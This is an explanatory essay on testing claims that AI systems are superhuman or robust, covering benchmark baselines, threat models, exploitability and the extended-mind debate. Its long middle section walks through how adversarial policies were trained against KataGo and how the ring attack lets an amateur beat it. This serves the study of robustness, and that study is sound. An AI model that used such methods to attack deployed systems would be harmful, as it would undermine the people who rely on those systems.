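# Should claims that an AI is superhuman or robust be tested against people with tools?

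## What the claims say and who they are tested against

Developers call an AI system superhuman when it does a task better than the best humans, and robust when it keeps performing well while someone is trying to make it fail. The clearest examples of superhuman play are chess and Go programs, which beat even the best unaided humans.

Some programs described as superhuman lose to people far below champion strength. Someone runs software against a copy of the program until the software finds a situation that the program handles badly. A person then learns to exploit that situation and wins without computer help during the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reported such a defeat for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asked whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat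 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would be "good at chess" if it could defeat a champion and still lose to an amateur.

The answer depends on whether the claim is about capability or robustness. A capability claim is that the system does the task better than people do, while a robustness claim is about how hard it is to make the system fail. A loss to a well-prepared amateur may be enough to refute a robustness claim, but it barely weakens a capability claim if the program goes on beating champions the next day.

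### Superhuman compared with whom

Researchers were arguing over the word "superhuman" before the debate involved adversaries. Chess programs were called superhuman because they beat world champions. The standard was lower in language research, as *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) showed for natural language understanding. The paper examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks with a public leaderboard, where the best systems scored above the "human baseline" on six tasks. That baseline came mostly from crowdworkers. On one task of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 items, about 3% of the test, while the systems were tested on all of it. On another task, they earned $3.60 an hour.

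Some of the answer keys were also wrong. In one passage, shower gel is described as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks the statement that washing your hair with shower gel is bad as true. A careful reader loses that point, while a system trained on similar data may learn an accidental pattern that leads to the expected answer. Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had real evidence of superhuman language understanding or had shown that humans were better.

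The complaint about how researchers measured human performance still largely applies, though the systems of 2023 are long out of date. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduce tests of question-answering about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. The study then put 960 such questions to people under controlled conditions and to 20 AI models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the models beat them. When people read the same questions first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six of the same 20 models beat them.

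One of the ten benchmarks in that study, V\*, consists of questions about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but participants in the new study scored only 60.6% under the best conditions. Kang and colleagues suspect that people could not see the details on a fixed-size screen, and they recommend either allowing zooming or labeling the human score as limited by the display. If they are right, whether a model counts as superhuman on V\* may depend on whether the people it is compared with could zoom in.

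A system's comparison class is the set of people, tools and time limits it is tested against. Some recent definitions specify this class. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves its top grade for systems that surpass groups of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, under identical conditions and the same cap on price. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to any use of human yardsticks, arguing that systems can pass human performance without imitating people and that tests built around human skills limit what evaluators look for. That is a fair point about what developers should aim at, but a developer who has already called a system "superhuman" has compared it with people, and readers are entitled to know which people.

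### Average case and worst case

Capability claims are usually about average-case performance, which is how well a system does on typical inputs or against typical opponents. Robustness claims are usually about worst-case performance, which is how well it does on the most damaging inputs or against the most damaging opponents. The two kinds of claim therefore need different tests.

A tester can estimate an average by taking the mean of a few hundred random cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains why random cases reveal little about the worst case. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. The tester can therefore hardly tell this system from one that never fails, but an adversary who searches for the failure may find it.

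Carlini and colleagues gave a precise measure of robustness for image classifiers. An adversary may alter each picture by no more than a small fixed amount, and the measure is the largest error that any permitted alteration causes, averaged over many pictures. An ordinary accuracy test averages the error on unaltered pictures instead. They noted in 2019 that small alterations could often reduce better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing. They described robustness as "orthogonal to performance", meaning that progress on one need not bring progress on the other.

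### A complete claim

A claim that someone could check has roughly this form:

*System S succeeds with probability at least p against adversaries in class A, who have tools T, access Q and budget B.*

A is the class of adversaries, for instance professional Go players or experienced fraudsters. T is the software and other aids they may use. Q is what they can see of the system and do to it, and B is the time, money and computation they have available. A robustness claim has to hold against every adversary in the class, while a capability claim may concern only the typical one. If a task has no opponent, as in reading an X-ray, "succeeds against" means "scores higher than".

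Security researchers call most of this a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows, can access and can spend. Carlini and colleagues argued that without one, a claimed defence is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the maker sets no limits, an attacker can refute the claim by breaking in and rewriting the program, and nobody learns anything. If the maker can rule out each successful attack after the event, no experiment could count against the claim. A critic who wants to refute a claim must also stay within the limits it states. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that published attack success rates are not comparable if they were measured under different threat models.

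In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses "grey-box" for anything in between. Wang and colleagues use the term in a narrower sense that is more useful here, for an adversary who can run the system on chosen inputs but cannot see its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

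An invented example shows how much the terms matter. Suppose a company sells a program that inspects scanned invoices, and claims that it catches at least 99% of forgeries by experienced fraudsters. Every fraudster has bought a copy and can run drafts through it, so A and Q stay fixed. Only the tools and the time vary. The share of forgeries caught might look like this:

| Tools | One hour per forgery | One week per forgery |
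|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Software that alters and retests drafts | 99.1% | 38% |

For the same program, the claim is true in three cells and false in the fourth, where the person has both the software and extra time. Neither helps much alone, whether the person edits by hand for longer or uses the software for only an hour. A customer who reads only "99%" cannot tell which cell the company tested.

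Suppose the week-long search finds that a faint grey line down the left margin makes the program accept almost any invoice. The fraudster tells a friend, who draws the line with a pencil in under a minute. An observer would place the friend in the top left cell, as a person working by hand for less than an hour, yet the forgery succeeds. The search software was a preparation tool, used before the contest to find a weakness. A live tool is used during the contest, like a chess engine that a player consults between moves. A claim that restricts only live tools does not account for attacks like the friend's, and a budget that counts only the minute with the pencil leaves out the week of searching. Wang and colleagues accordingly tracked both the computation used to train their Go-playing adversary and the computation it used during games.

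The company might retrain its program to reject grey margins and announce that the trick no longer works. That would test the new program against an attack developed against the old one. In an adaptive attack, the adversary designs or retrains the attack against the specific defence being tested. Here, that means running the search again on the retrained program. Carlini and colleagues considered an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

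### Exploitability

The percentages in the table depend on which fraudsters the company happened to recruit. Game theory has a measure that avoids this dependence, at least for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Fix one player's strategy and call it x. The best response to x is whatever strategy does best against x, even if it is poor against everyone else. The value of the game, v, is what the player can expect when both sides play perfectly. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define exploitability as the gap between that value and the player's worst result:

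*exploitability(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y)*

Here u(x, y) is the average payoff to x against an opponent who plays y, and the minimum is the payoff to x against the best response.

Rock-paper-scissors makes the arithmetic easy. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The game treats both players alike, so v is 0. Take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against an opponent who always makes the same choice, this player's average score per round is:

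- against constant rock: 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0
- against constant paper: 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25
- against constant scissors: 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25

An opponent who mixes the three choices gets a weighted average of these results, so they cannot do better than always playing paper. The rock-heavy player's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.25), or 0.25 points a round. Against a player who picks each option a third of the time, all three results are 0, so no opponent can gain anything.

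A league table could easily rank these two players the wrong way round. Against opponents who throw scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, the rock-heavy player earns 0.0625 points a round and the uniform player earns nothing. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that brittle AI players can likewise score well in tests against a fixed set of opponents, so it measures players against an exact best response.

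Exploitability has drawbacks too. Calculating it exactly requires covering the whole game, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly 10^170 positions. Any attack that someone finds gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The measure also ignores how hard the weakness was to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability, though they are clearly not equally good. The paper proposes telling such programs apart by how much training an opponent needs to learn to beat them. In the terms of the general claim, exploitability places no limit on B, and the two chess programs differ in the budget at which p falls sharply.

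### Non-transitivity

Constant paper is the best response to the rock-heavy player but a poor strategy otherwise, because constant scissors beats it every round. Constant scissors, in turn, loses to the rock-heavy player by 0.25 points a round. The three strategies are non-transitive, meaning that they form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

No single scale of strength can describe such a cycle. The Elo system, which rates chess players and many AI models, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. In a cycle, each of the three players would need a higher number than the player it beats, which is impossible, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists this failure among Elo's known defects. So "stronger" has no fixed meaning until someone names the opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) remarked in *Open-ended Learning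 in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that researchers want their agents to get stronger, "but against whom is unclear".

Wang and colleagues used the pattern to diagnose how an adversary beats a Go program. If it wins by playing better Go, it should also beat the ordinary players whom the program beats. If it loses to them, it is exploiting a specific weakness in the program.

Researchers disagree about how often cycles occur among very strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but those strategies are weak. They conjectured that cycles become scarce as skill rises. If so, a champion-level program should rarely lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat, and KataGo's defeat by such an opponent counts against the conjecture. *Game Arena* (2026) offers some evidence for it. Its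 tournament of language models at Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, showed no cycles in the full data, and the cycles that appeared in smaller samples vanished as the number of games grew.

However, a tournament can reveal cycles only among the players who enter it. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that observers have seen only in part. If only the rock-heavy player and constant scissors entered a league, the rock-heavy player would win easily, and the results would not show that constant paper beats it.

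## How an amateur came to beat KataGo at Go

In Go, two players, one with black stones and the other with white, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, so two adjacent stones there have six between them. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

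A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, which players call eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberties while the other is open. A group without two eyes may have to capture some of the stones around it to survive, and the side that runs out of liberties first is captured.

Black moves first, so White receives about 7.5 points of compensation, called komi, in an even game. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and puts down extra stones before White's first move. Traditionally, the maximum is nine of these handicap stones.

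### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019 as open-source software, so anyone can download and run it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares its two parts to a player's intuition and reading ahead. The first is a neural network that takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The second is a search that uses the network's output to decide which continuations to examine.

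The search builds a tree of future positions one at a time. At each of its own turns in the tree, KataGo follows the move c with the highest score:

*score(c) = V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) ÷ (1 + n(c))*

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions examined after move c, and P(c) is the probability the network gave that move. N is the number of positions examined so far from the current point in the tree, n(c) is the number examined after move c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that already look good, while the second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has examined little. At the opponent's turns, the search makes the same calculation from the opponent's side. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo generally plays the move it examined most.

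This can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose that α is 1, the favourite move has a value of 0.90, and the network gives the right move a probability of only 0.001 and a starting value of 0.50. After 10,000 visits, the right move scores 0.50 + 0.001 × 100, or 0.60, and the search still has not tried it. The search first tries it after about 160,000 visits, when the second term reaches 0.40. More search can therefore correct the network's bad estimates, but those same estimates determine where the search goes first.

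KataGo's network was trained on games KataGo played against itself. After each game, training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the results of the search, and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual result. A copy of KataGo is a very strong opponent, but it has the same blind spots, so neither side is likely to exploit them.

The case for calling KataGo superhuman was partly indirect. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days. They estimated that its network alone, with no search, played at about the level of a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 search visits per move it was much stronger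 than any human. Inferring that KataGo could beat professionals because it beat ELF OpenGo assumes that strength is transitive, which was a safe assumption for ordinary opponents.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They used KataGo's own training method, except that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, instead of against itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

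The team also changed the search. A program that plays itself can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary's network would have predicted the victim's replies badly. The adversary's search therefore drew moves from the victim's network at the victim's turns. This was a simplification, because it ignored the victim's own search. The team also tried running the victim's full search inside the adversary's, but that multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits.

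The adversary's network started with random weights because Wang and colleagues had ruled out access to KataGo's weights and hoped that a blank start would lead to unusual strategies instead of a slightly better KataGo. A random player loses every game to a strong one, which gives it little to learn from, so they first trained the adversary against older, weaker versions of KataGo. They moved to a harder version each time the adversary was winning often enough. Once they reached the latest version, they gradually increased the amount of search it used.

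The first adversary to succeed won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, dropped a few weak stones into KataGo's area and passed. KataGo passed in reply, which ended the game. Two people would have agreed that the weak stones were dead and taken them off. The computer rules in these games removed only stones that were certain to die, and they awarded an empty region to a player only if it bordered no enemy stones. With the weak stones still on the board, KataGo lost most of its territory, and the adversary's corner was enough to win.

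This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of what KataGo had used. Gleave and colleagues recount that some Go players doubted it was a real exploit, because it works only under computer scoring. The doubters were right that it reveals nothing about Go as people play it. But KataGo had trained under these rules more than any others, and the team had switched off the options that make it behave like a polite human opponent, so it lost at the game it was set up to play.

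The team then wrote a fix by hand, which stopped KataGo from passing until nothing was left to gain or lose. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the fixed program. The fix weakened KataGo only slightly, as the fixed version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

But the repair created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whichever side moves first loses its stones, so neither player should move there. A program that isn't allowed to pass can run out of other moves and have to play into the standoff. In one position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the repaired version with the same amount of search plays on and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary, started from an early KataGo network, kept setting up such positions.

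### The ring

Their main run against the repaired program, starting again from a random network, produced a different strategy, the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounds it from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere as though the group were safe. By the time KataGo defends, it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to decide the game.

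Wang and colleagues tested the strongest version of this adversary against KataGo at several levels of search. The adversary used only 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Repaired, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Original, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

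The third row shows that the adversary was not merely exploiting the repair. The last two rows are less precise, because 36 wins in 50 games is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The team also had to split the search across 1,024 parallel threads to finish these games in reasonable time, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Still, 10 million visits takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many in its games against professionals. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe at any setting practical for a user.

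Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14.0% of KataGo's own total. That is far too much computing for a hobbyist with one machine, yet it did not produce a better Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the adversary twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, the project's page of game records. He also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The adversary was at some disadvantage because its search predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. But other novices also beat it during the month the team ran it on a public Go server.

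Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help either, and may have made it worse. A strong Go player gains from reading further ahead, but this adversary apparently relied on a pattern in its opponent's errors that extra reading didn't help it exploit.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A human onlooker who could count the ring's liberties would have seen the danger much earlier.

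Wu's explanation is that the network miscounts liberties. It has no built-in routine for counting them, so it had to learn one in training. Each layer of the network combines information from neighbouring points, so in an ordinary group, information about liberties can pass from stone to stone until it reaches the far end. A ring has no far end, so the same liberties can come round again, and the network may count them twice.

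In the smallest ring, for example, eight stones surround a single empty point and have 13 liberties, 12 outside and one inside. If the count went round the ring twice, the network would treat the group as having up to 26. The ring would then look almost impossible to capture in time, even though the opponent was well on the way to capturing it.

Measurements inside the network fit this account but do not prove it. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one stone, so that a ring was closed in one and open in the other. The network's internal activity was similar in the earlier layers, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Part of the network therefore responds specifically to closed rings, but it remains unclear whether that part counts liberties.

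Other Go programs shared the flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong open-source program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Gleave and colleagues think the best human players would struggle to win even 1%. Separately, Timbers and colleagues had trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Their opponent won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits a move.

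### Kellin Pelrine plays the ring himself

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied records of the adversary's games until he understood its strategy, then used the strategy himself. *Human games* specifies that no program helped him during play and that his only computer assistance was studying those records beforehand.

His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and then the strongest program available on KGS, a public Go server. Its operators had no connection with the team. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as usual, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

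He then gave the same program nine handicap stones and won again. The team estimates that a top professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary, the program he had learned from, which had won about one game in 16. His nine games are too few for an exact comparison, and the settings may have differed. The likely reason for the gap is that the adversary had learned to predict KataGo's replies in detail, and Leela Zero often replied differently. Pelrine understood the idea of the ring and could adjust to whatever his opponent did.

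For anyone defending a system, this is worse than the adversary's 97.3% win rate. Finding the attack took a lot of computation, but only once, in a laboratory, on a copy of a public program. A person could then use the idea against other programs, including ones whose weights and move probabilities they had never seen. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several more programs, among them FineArt, a leading Chinese program whose code is not public.

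The search software was a preparation tool, and it seems to have been necessary. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, none of them had exploited the weakness. The next section discusses how much of the credit for the wins belongs to Pelrine and how much to the software.

### Was KataGo still superhuman?

One reaction to these games was that there were "no superhuman Go AIs", since a strong human player could beat the best of them almost at will. Adam Gleave, one of the project's leaders, preferred to call the programs "typically superhuman". Wu called KataGo "superhuman on average", but not in the worst case.

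The three positions differ mainly over which humans a program must beat to count as superhuman. Nobody disputed that Pelrine won, or that a professional playing ordinary Go against KataGo on even terms would lose. If a superhuman program must beat every human, including those who have studied its particular faults, then KataGo in 2023 was not superhuman, and the first position is correct. But that is an odd use of the word, because KataGo would have stopped being superhuman on the day Pelrine learned the ring attack, even though it played everyone else as well as before.

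Gleave's and Wu's versions both keep the information that a reader needs, but Wu's is better. KataGo reliably beat the strongest players and just as reliably lost to a prepared amateur. Wu's contrast between "on average" and "worst case" at least points to that difference, whereas Gleave's "typically" could mean that KataGo's play varied from day to day. Neither version mentions the effort needed to find the worst case, which for KataGo was 2,223 GPU-days the first time and some hours of study for each person after that.

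Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives* in August 2026, is more dismissive. He regards KataGo as just a very good Go player, which makes mistakes as every Go player does. He thinks anyone who hunted for Shin Jinseo's weaknesses would find some too. He considers such hunting "kind of rude" and rather pointless, because the developers can train the program on whatever positions it gets wrong.

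Morse is right that a weakness somewhere was inevitable. Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so any fixed player has a best response that beats it, as Wang and colleagues say before describing their attack. But the comparison with a human champion fails because a champion is not a fixed player. Nobody can copy Shin and play millions of practice games against him overnight, and a champion who lost a large ring of stones in one game would watch for rings in the next. KataGo repeated the error in game after game because a released version does not learn from its losses. Wu's project began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and a later section covers how well that worked.

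Morse notes that KataGo's mistakes in normal play are tiny, often a fraction of a point. He believes that even a perfect player with no knowledge of KataGo's faults would gain less than one stone on it, or about 14 points, over a whole game. KataGo can lose far more than that when a ring of its stones is captured. Both can be true because a perfect player who did not know about the ring would have no reason to steer towards it.

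### Shin Jinseo's match

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described him as the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's earlier win. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's report on the second game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), more carefully called Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, and added that he had done so with two handicap stones.

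The organisers gave Shin that handicap in every game, along with five hours of thinking time and 30 seconds a move once it ran out. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. The second game lasted about 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo made roughly 150 moves, so it could have used at most about 50 minutes of that. Go Magic's course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that these conditions were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances, since people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

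Two stones are worth 17 to 19 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that an estimate of the type KataGo makes put Shin's chance of winning at 99% as the third game began, but such estimates are calculated as if both sides will go on to play like a strong program. FineArt's record is a better guide. According to Morse, it regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games, at a minute a move, and wins about 90% of them. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. Before the match, people in the Go world thought a single win for Shin would be a success.

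Shin lost the first game badly. KataGo's first move was a strange approach to one of his corners, and he took this to mean it would try to trick him instead of choosing the best moves. As Morse tells it, he became too cautious, then overcorrected and started a fight in the centre that he could not win. He resigned after 245 moves, according to Segye Ilbo's report of the day, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026).

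Shin opened the second game as planned, with a long, complicated corner sequence that players call the flying knife. It fills a large part of the board early, which leaves the stronger side fewer chances to catch up. Morse says that KataGo went along with the sequence because it is extremely hard to work out from scratch, but Shin had memorised the correct answers from KataGo itself. He survived a dangerous fight in the middle of the game and won by 4.5 points. In the third game he avoided fighting, built up secure territory and won by 11.5 points.

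Shin had therefore also prepared with a tool, the same program he faced in the match. Pelrine studied games in which KataGo went wrong so that he could make it go wrong again, whereas Shin had learned from the moves it gets right. His knowledge of the program did shape his choice of opening, but the opening was sound Go and would have helped him protect a lead against any stronger player. After the match he told the Korean news outlet Edaily that he had gone back to his own style instead of imitating AI (이데일리, *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서*, 2026).

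Morse says the ring attack was "not at all" part of the wins. Apparently no rule prevented it. He told Lantz that Shin could have tried such an attack, but that it would have been "lame", since anyone could do it and the public wanted to see Shin play KataGo properly. Morse also thinks the obvious versions no longer work. Shin did not try any, so the match provides no evidence about whether they do.

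Shin's third game against KataGo gives fairly direct evidence about their relative strength. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained only about seven points on him over 221 moves, compared with about 14 in the second game. Seven points is close to the value of moving first. Morse remarks that the third game would imply a close contest even if Shin's only handicap had been moving first without komi, but adds that he does not believe this.

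He has good reasons for doubt. With an 18-point lead, Shin could deliberately give away points to keep the position simple, which a player who starts level cannot do. KataGo also seems to have played without its handicap mode. That mode, learned from games between a copy with more search and a copy with less, makes the program choose aggressive complications that a weaker opponent will probably misread. Morse suspects that it could have won KataGo the second game. Shin also played only three games, and he lost one of them heavily.

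So the claim that KataGo is better than the best human still stands after the match, but the result suggests that the gap under these conditions is nearer two stones than the three or four that FineArt's record might have led people to expect. Pelrine's games cannot be placed on that scale. The best player in the world needed two stones from KataGo, and Pelrine, an amateur, gave a version of KataGo nine, which would put Pelrine 11 stones ahead of a player who would presumably beat him every time.

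The sponsors hope to hold the match every year and to make KataGo stronger each time. Next year, KataGo may play with its handicap mode on and be allowed to compute during Shin's turns, with the handicap still at two stones. Shin told Edaily that he would like to try again from a worse position.

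## Whose win is it? Otto's notebook and the coached player

Kellin Pelrine had no computer beside him when he beat KataGo, but he had learned the winning strategy from a program. Some people who discussed the games gave him the credit, while others thought much of it belonged to the program. They disagreed partly about when a tool counts as part of the person who uses it. Philosophers of mind have debated this for decades, and their best-known example is a man with a notebook.

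### Inga and Otto

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks to the museum too.

Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her. They then imagine a twin of Otto with an identical brain and body who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and walks there instead. The natural explanation is that the two men have different beliefs about the museum, though only their notebooks differ.

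The argument relies on what philosophers now call the parity principle: something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking inside the head. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Imagining a shape rotated by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated shapes just as fast, we would probably call its work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

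The Tetris button contributes to thinking only while the player is using it, whereas Otto's notebook is supposed to hold a belief even when it is closed. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make it reasonable to call the written address a belief:

- The notebook is always there, and Otto rarely acts without checking it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
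- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. A guidebook that Otto consulted only once would probably not qualify.

### Using a tool or including it

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that an object is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. They point out that the nerve cells that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle but are not part of it.

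Adams and Aizawa think that whether something belongs to a mind depends on the kind of process inside it. They think that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while the words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers share a convention. They also argue that brains can recognise faces and use language, and the electronic devices they list cannot, because brains process information differently. That evidence is weaker now that phones recognise faces and chatbots hold conversations, though perhaps not in the way that people do. Adams and Aizawa also concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

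Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that nobody had claimed the pencil thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think either, but it is part of a system that does. He and Chalmers had asked when an object becomes part of such a system rather than just a tool it uses, and they answered by pointing to the features of Otto's case.

Clark answers the point about conventional meaning by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, which they can call up and read. The writing on those pages depends on convention for its meaning, but we would surely count the stored pages as part of the Martians' memory. If so, being written in English cannot by itself disqualify Otto's notes from being part of his.

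I think this answers the charge of fallacy well, but it makes the whole case depend on the four features. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, challenges them with the example of directory assistance, the telephone service that gives callers any listed number. The operator is always available and easy to reach, and callers trust the answer. If the first three features were enough, everyone with a telephone would already have beliefs about every listed person's number, which is absurd.

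Adding the fourth feature avoids this result, because callers have never considered most of those numbers. But Rupert argues that Clark and Chalmers cannot comfortably insist on it. We don't require people to have consciously accepted every belief stored in their brains, so requiring this for beliefs stored in a notebook would be arbitrary. Conscious acceptance also happens inside the person, so the requirement gives the body back the special status that the theory was meant to remove.

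Rupert prefers a more modest view, called embedded cognition. It holds that people depend on tools to think, often far more than psychologists had assumed, but that the tools remain outside the mind. He compares this to Germany's invasion of Poland, which nobody can fully understand without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, though that economy was not part of the invasion. If the modest view explains the same behaviour, he sees no reason to count the tools as part of the mind. Rupert (2009), in *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, draws the mind's boundaries around an integrated set of mechanisms that contribute to a person's thinking. The set must also be "relatively durable", which would exclude a device borrowed for an afternoon.

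The debate has since reached language models. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) put 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into a searchable database. When a user asks a question, an app finds relevant passages and sends them to a language model, which answers as Clark. The team named the system Digital Andy, and it looks a lot like Otto, with the database as its notebook.

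The paper nevertheless concludes that the model and its database do not form an extended mind, or even an extended computing system. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app chooses which passages this model receives, without any request from the model. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem. They say it would be at least as natural to call the model part of the app as to call the app part of the model. Models that decide when to search do not have this problem. A footnote attributes the view to Smart, the lead author, and records that the three disagree about how much it matters, so Clark's name on the paper does not mean that he has added a fifth condition.

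### Three players

Suppose that three people each beat a strong Go program. One wears a hidden earpiece, through which a friend reads out moves from an engine. Another has memorised a long sequence of moves that an engine found, and the program happens to follow it. The third has studied an adversarial program's games, as Pelrine did, and learned a general strategy from them. Here is how they compare with Otto during the game:

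| Feature | Live engine | Memorised line | Learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always available | Only while the connection lasts | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to get at | Yes | Yes, if the player's memory holds | Yes, but applying it takes work |
| Trusted automatically | Yes | Yes | Largely, though the player checks that it fits the position |
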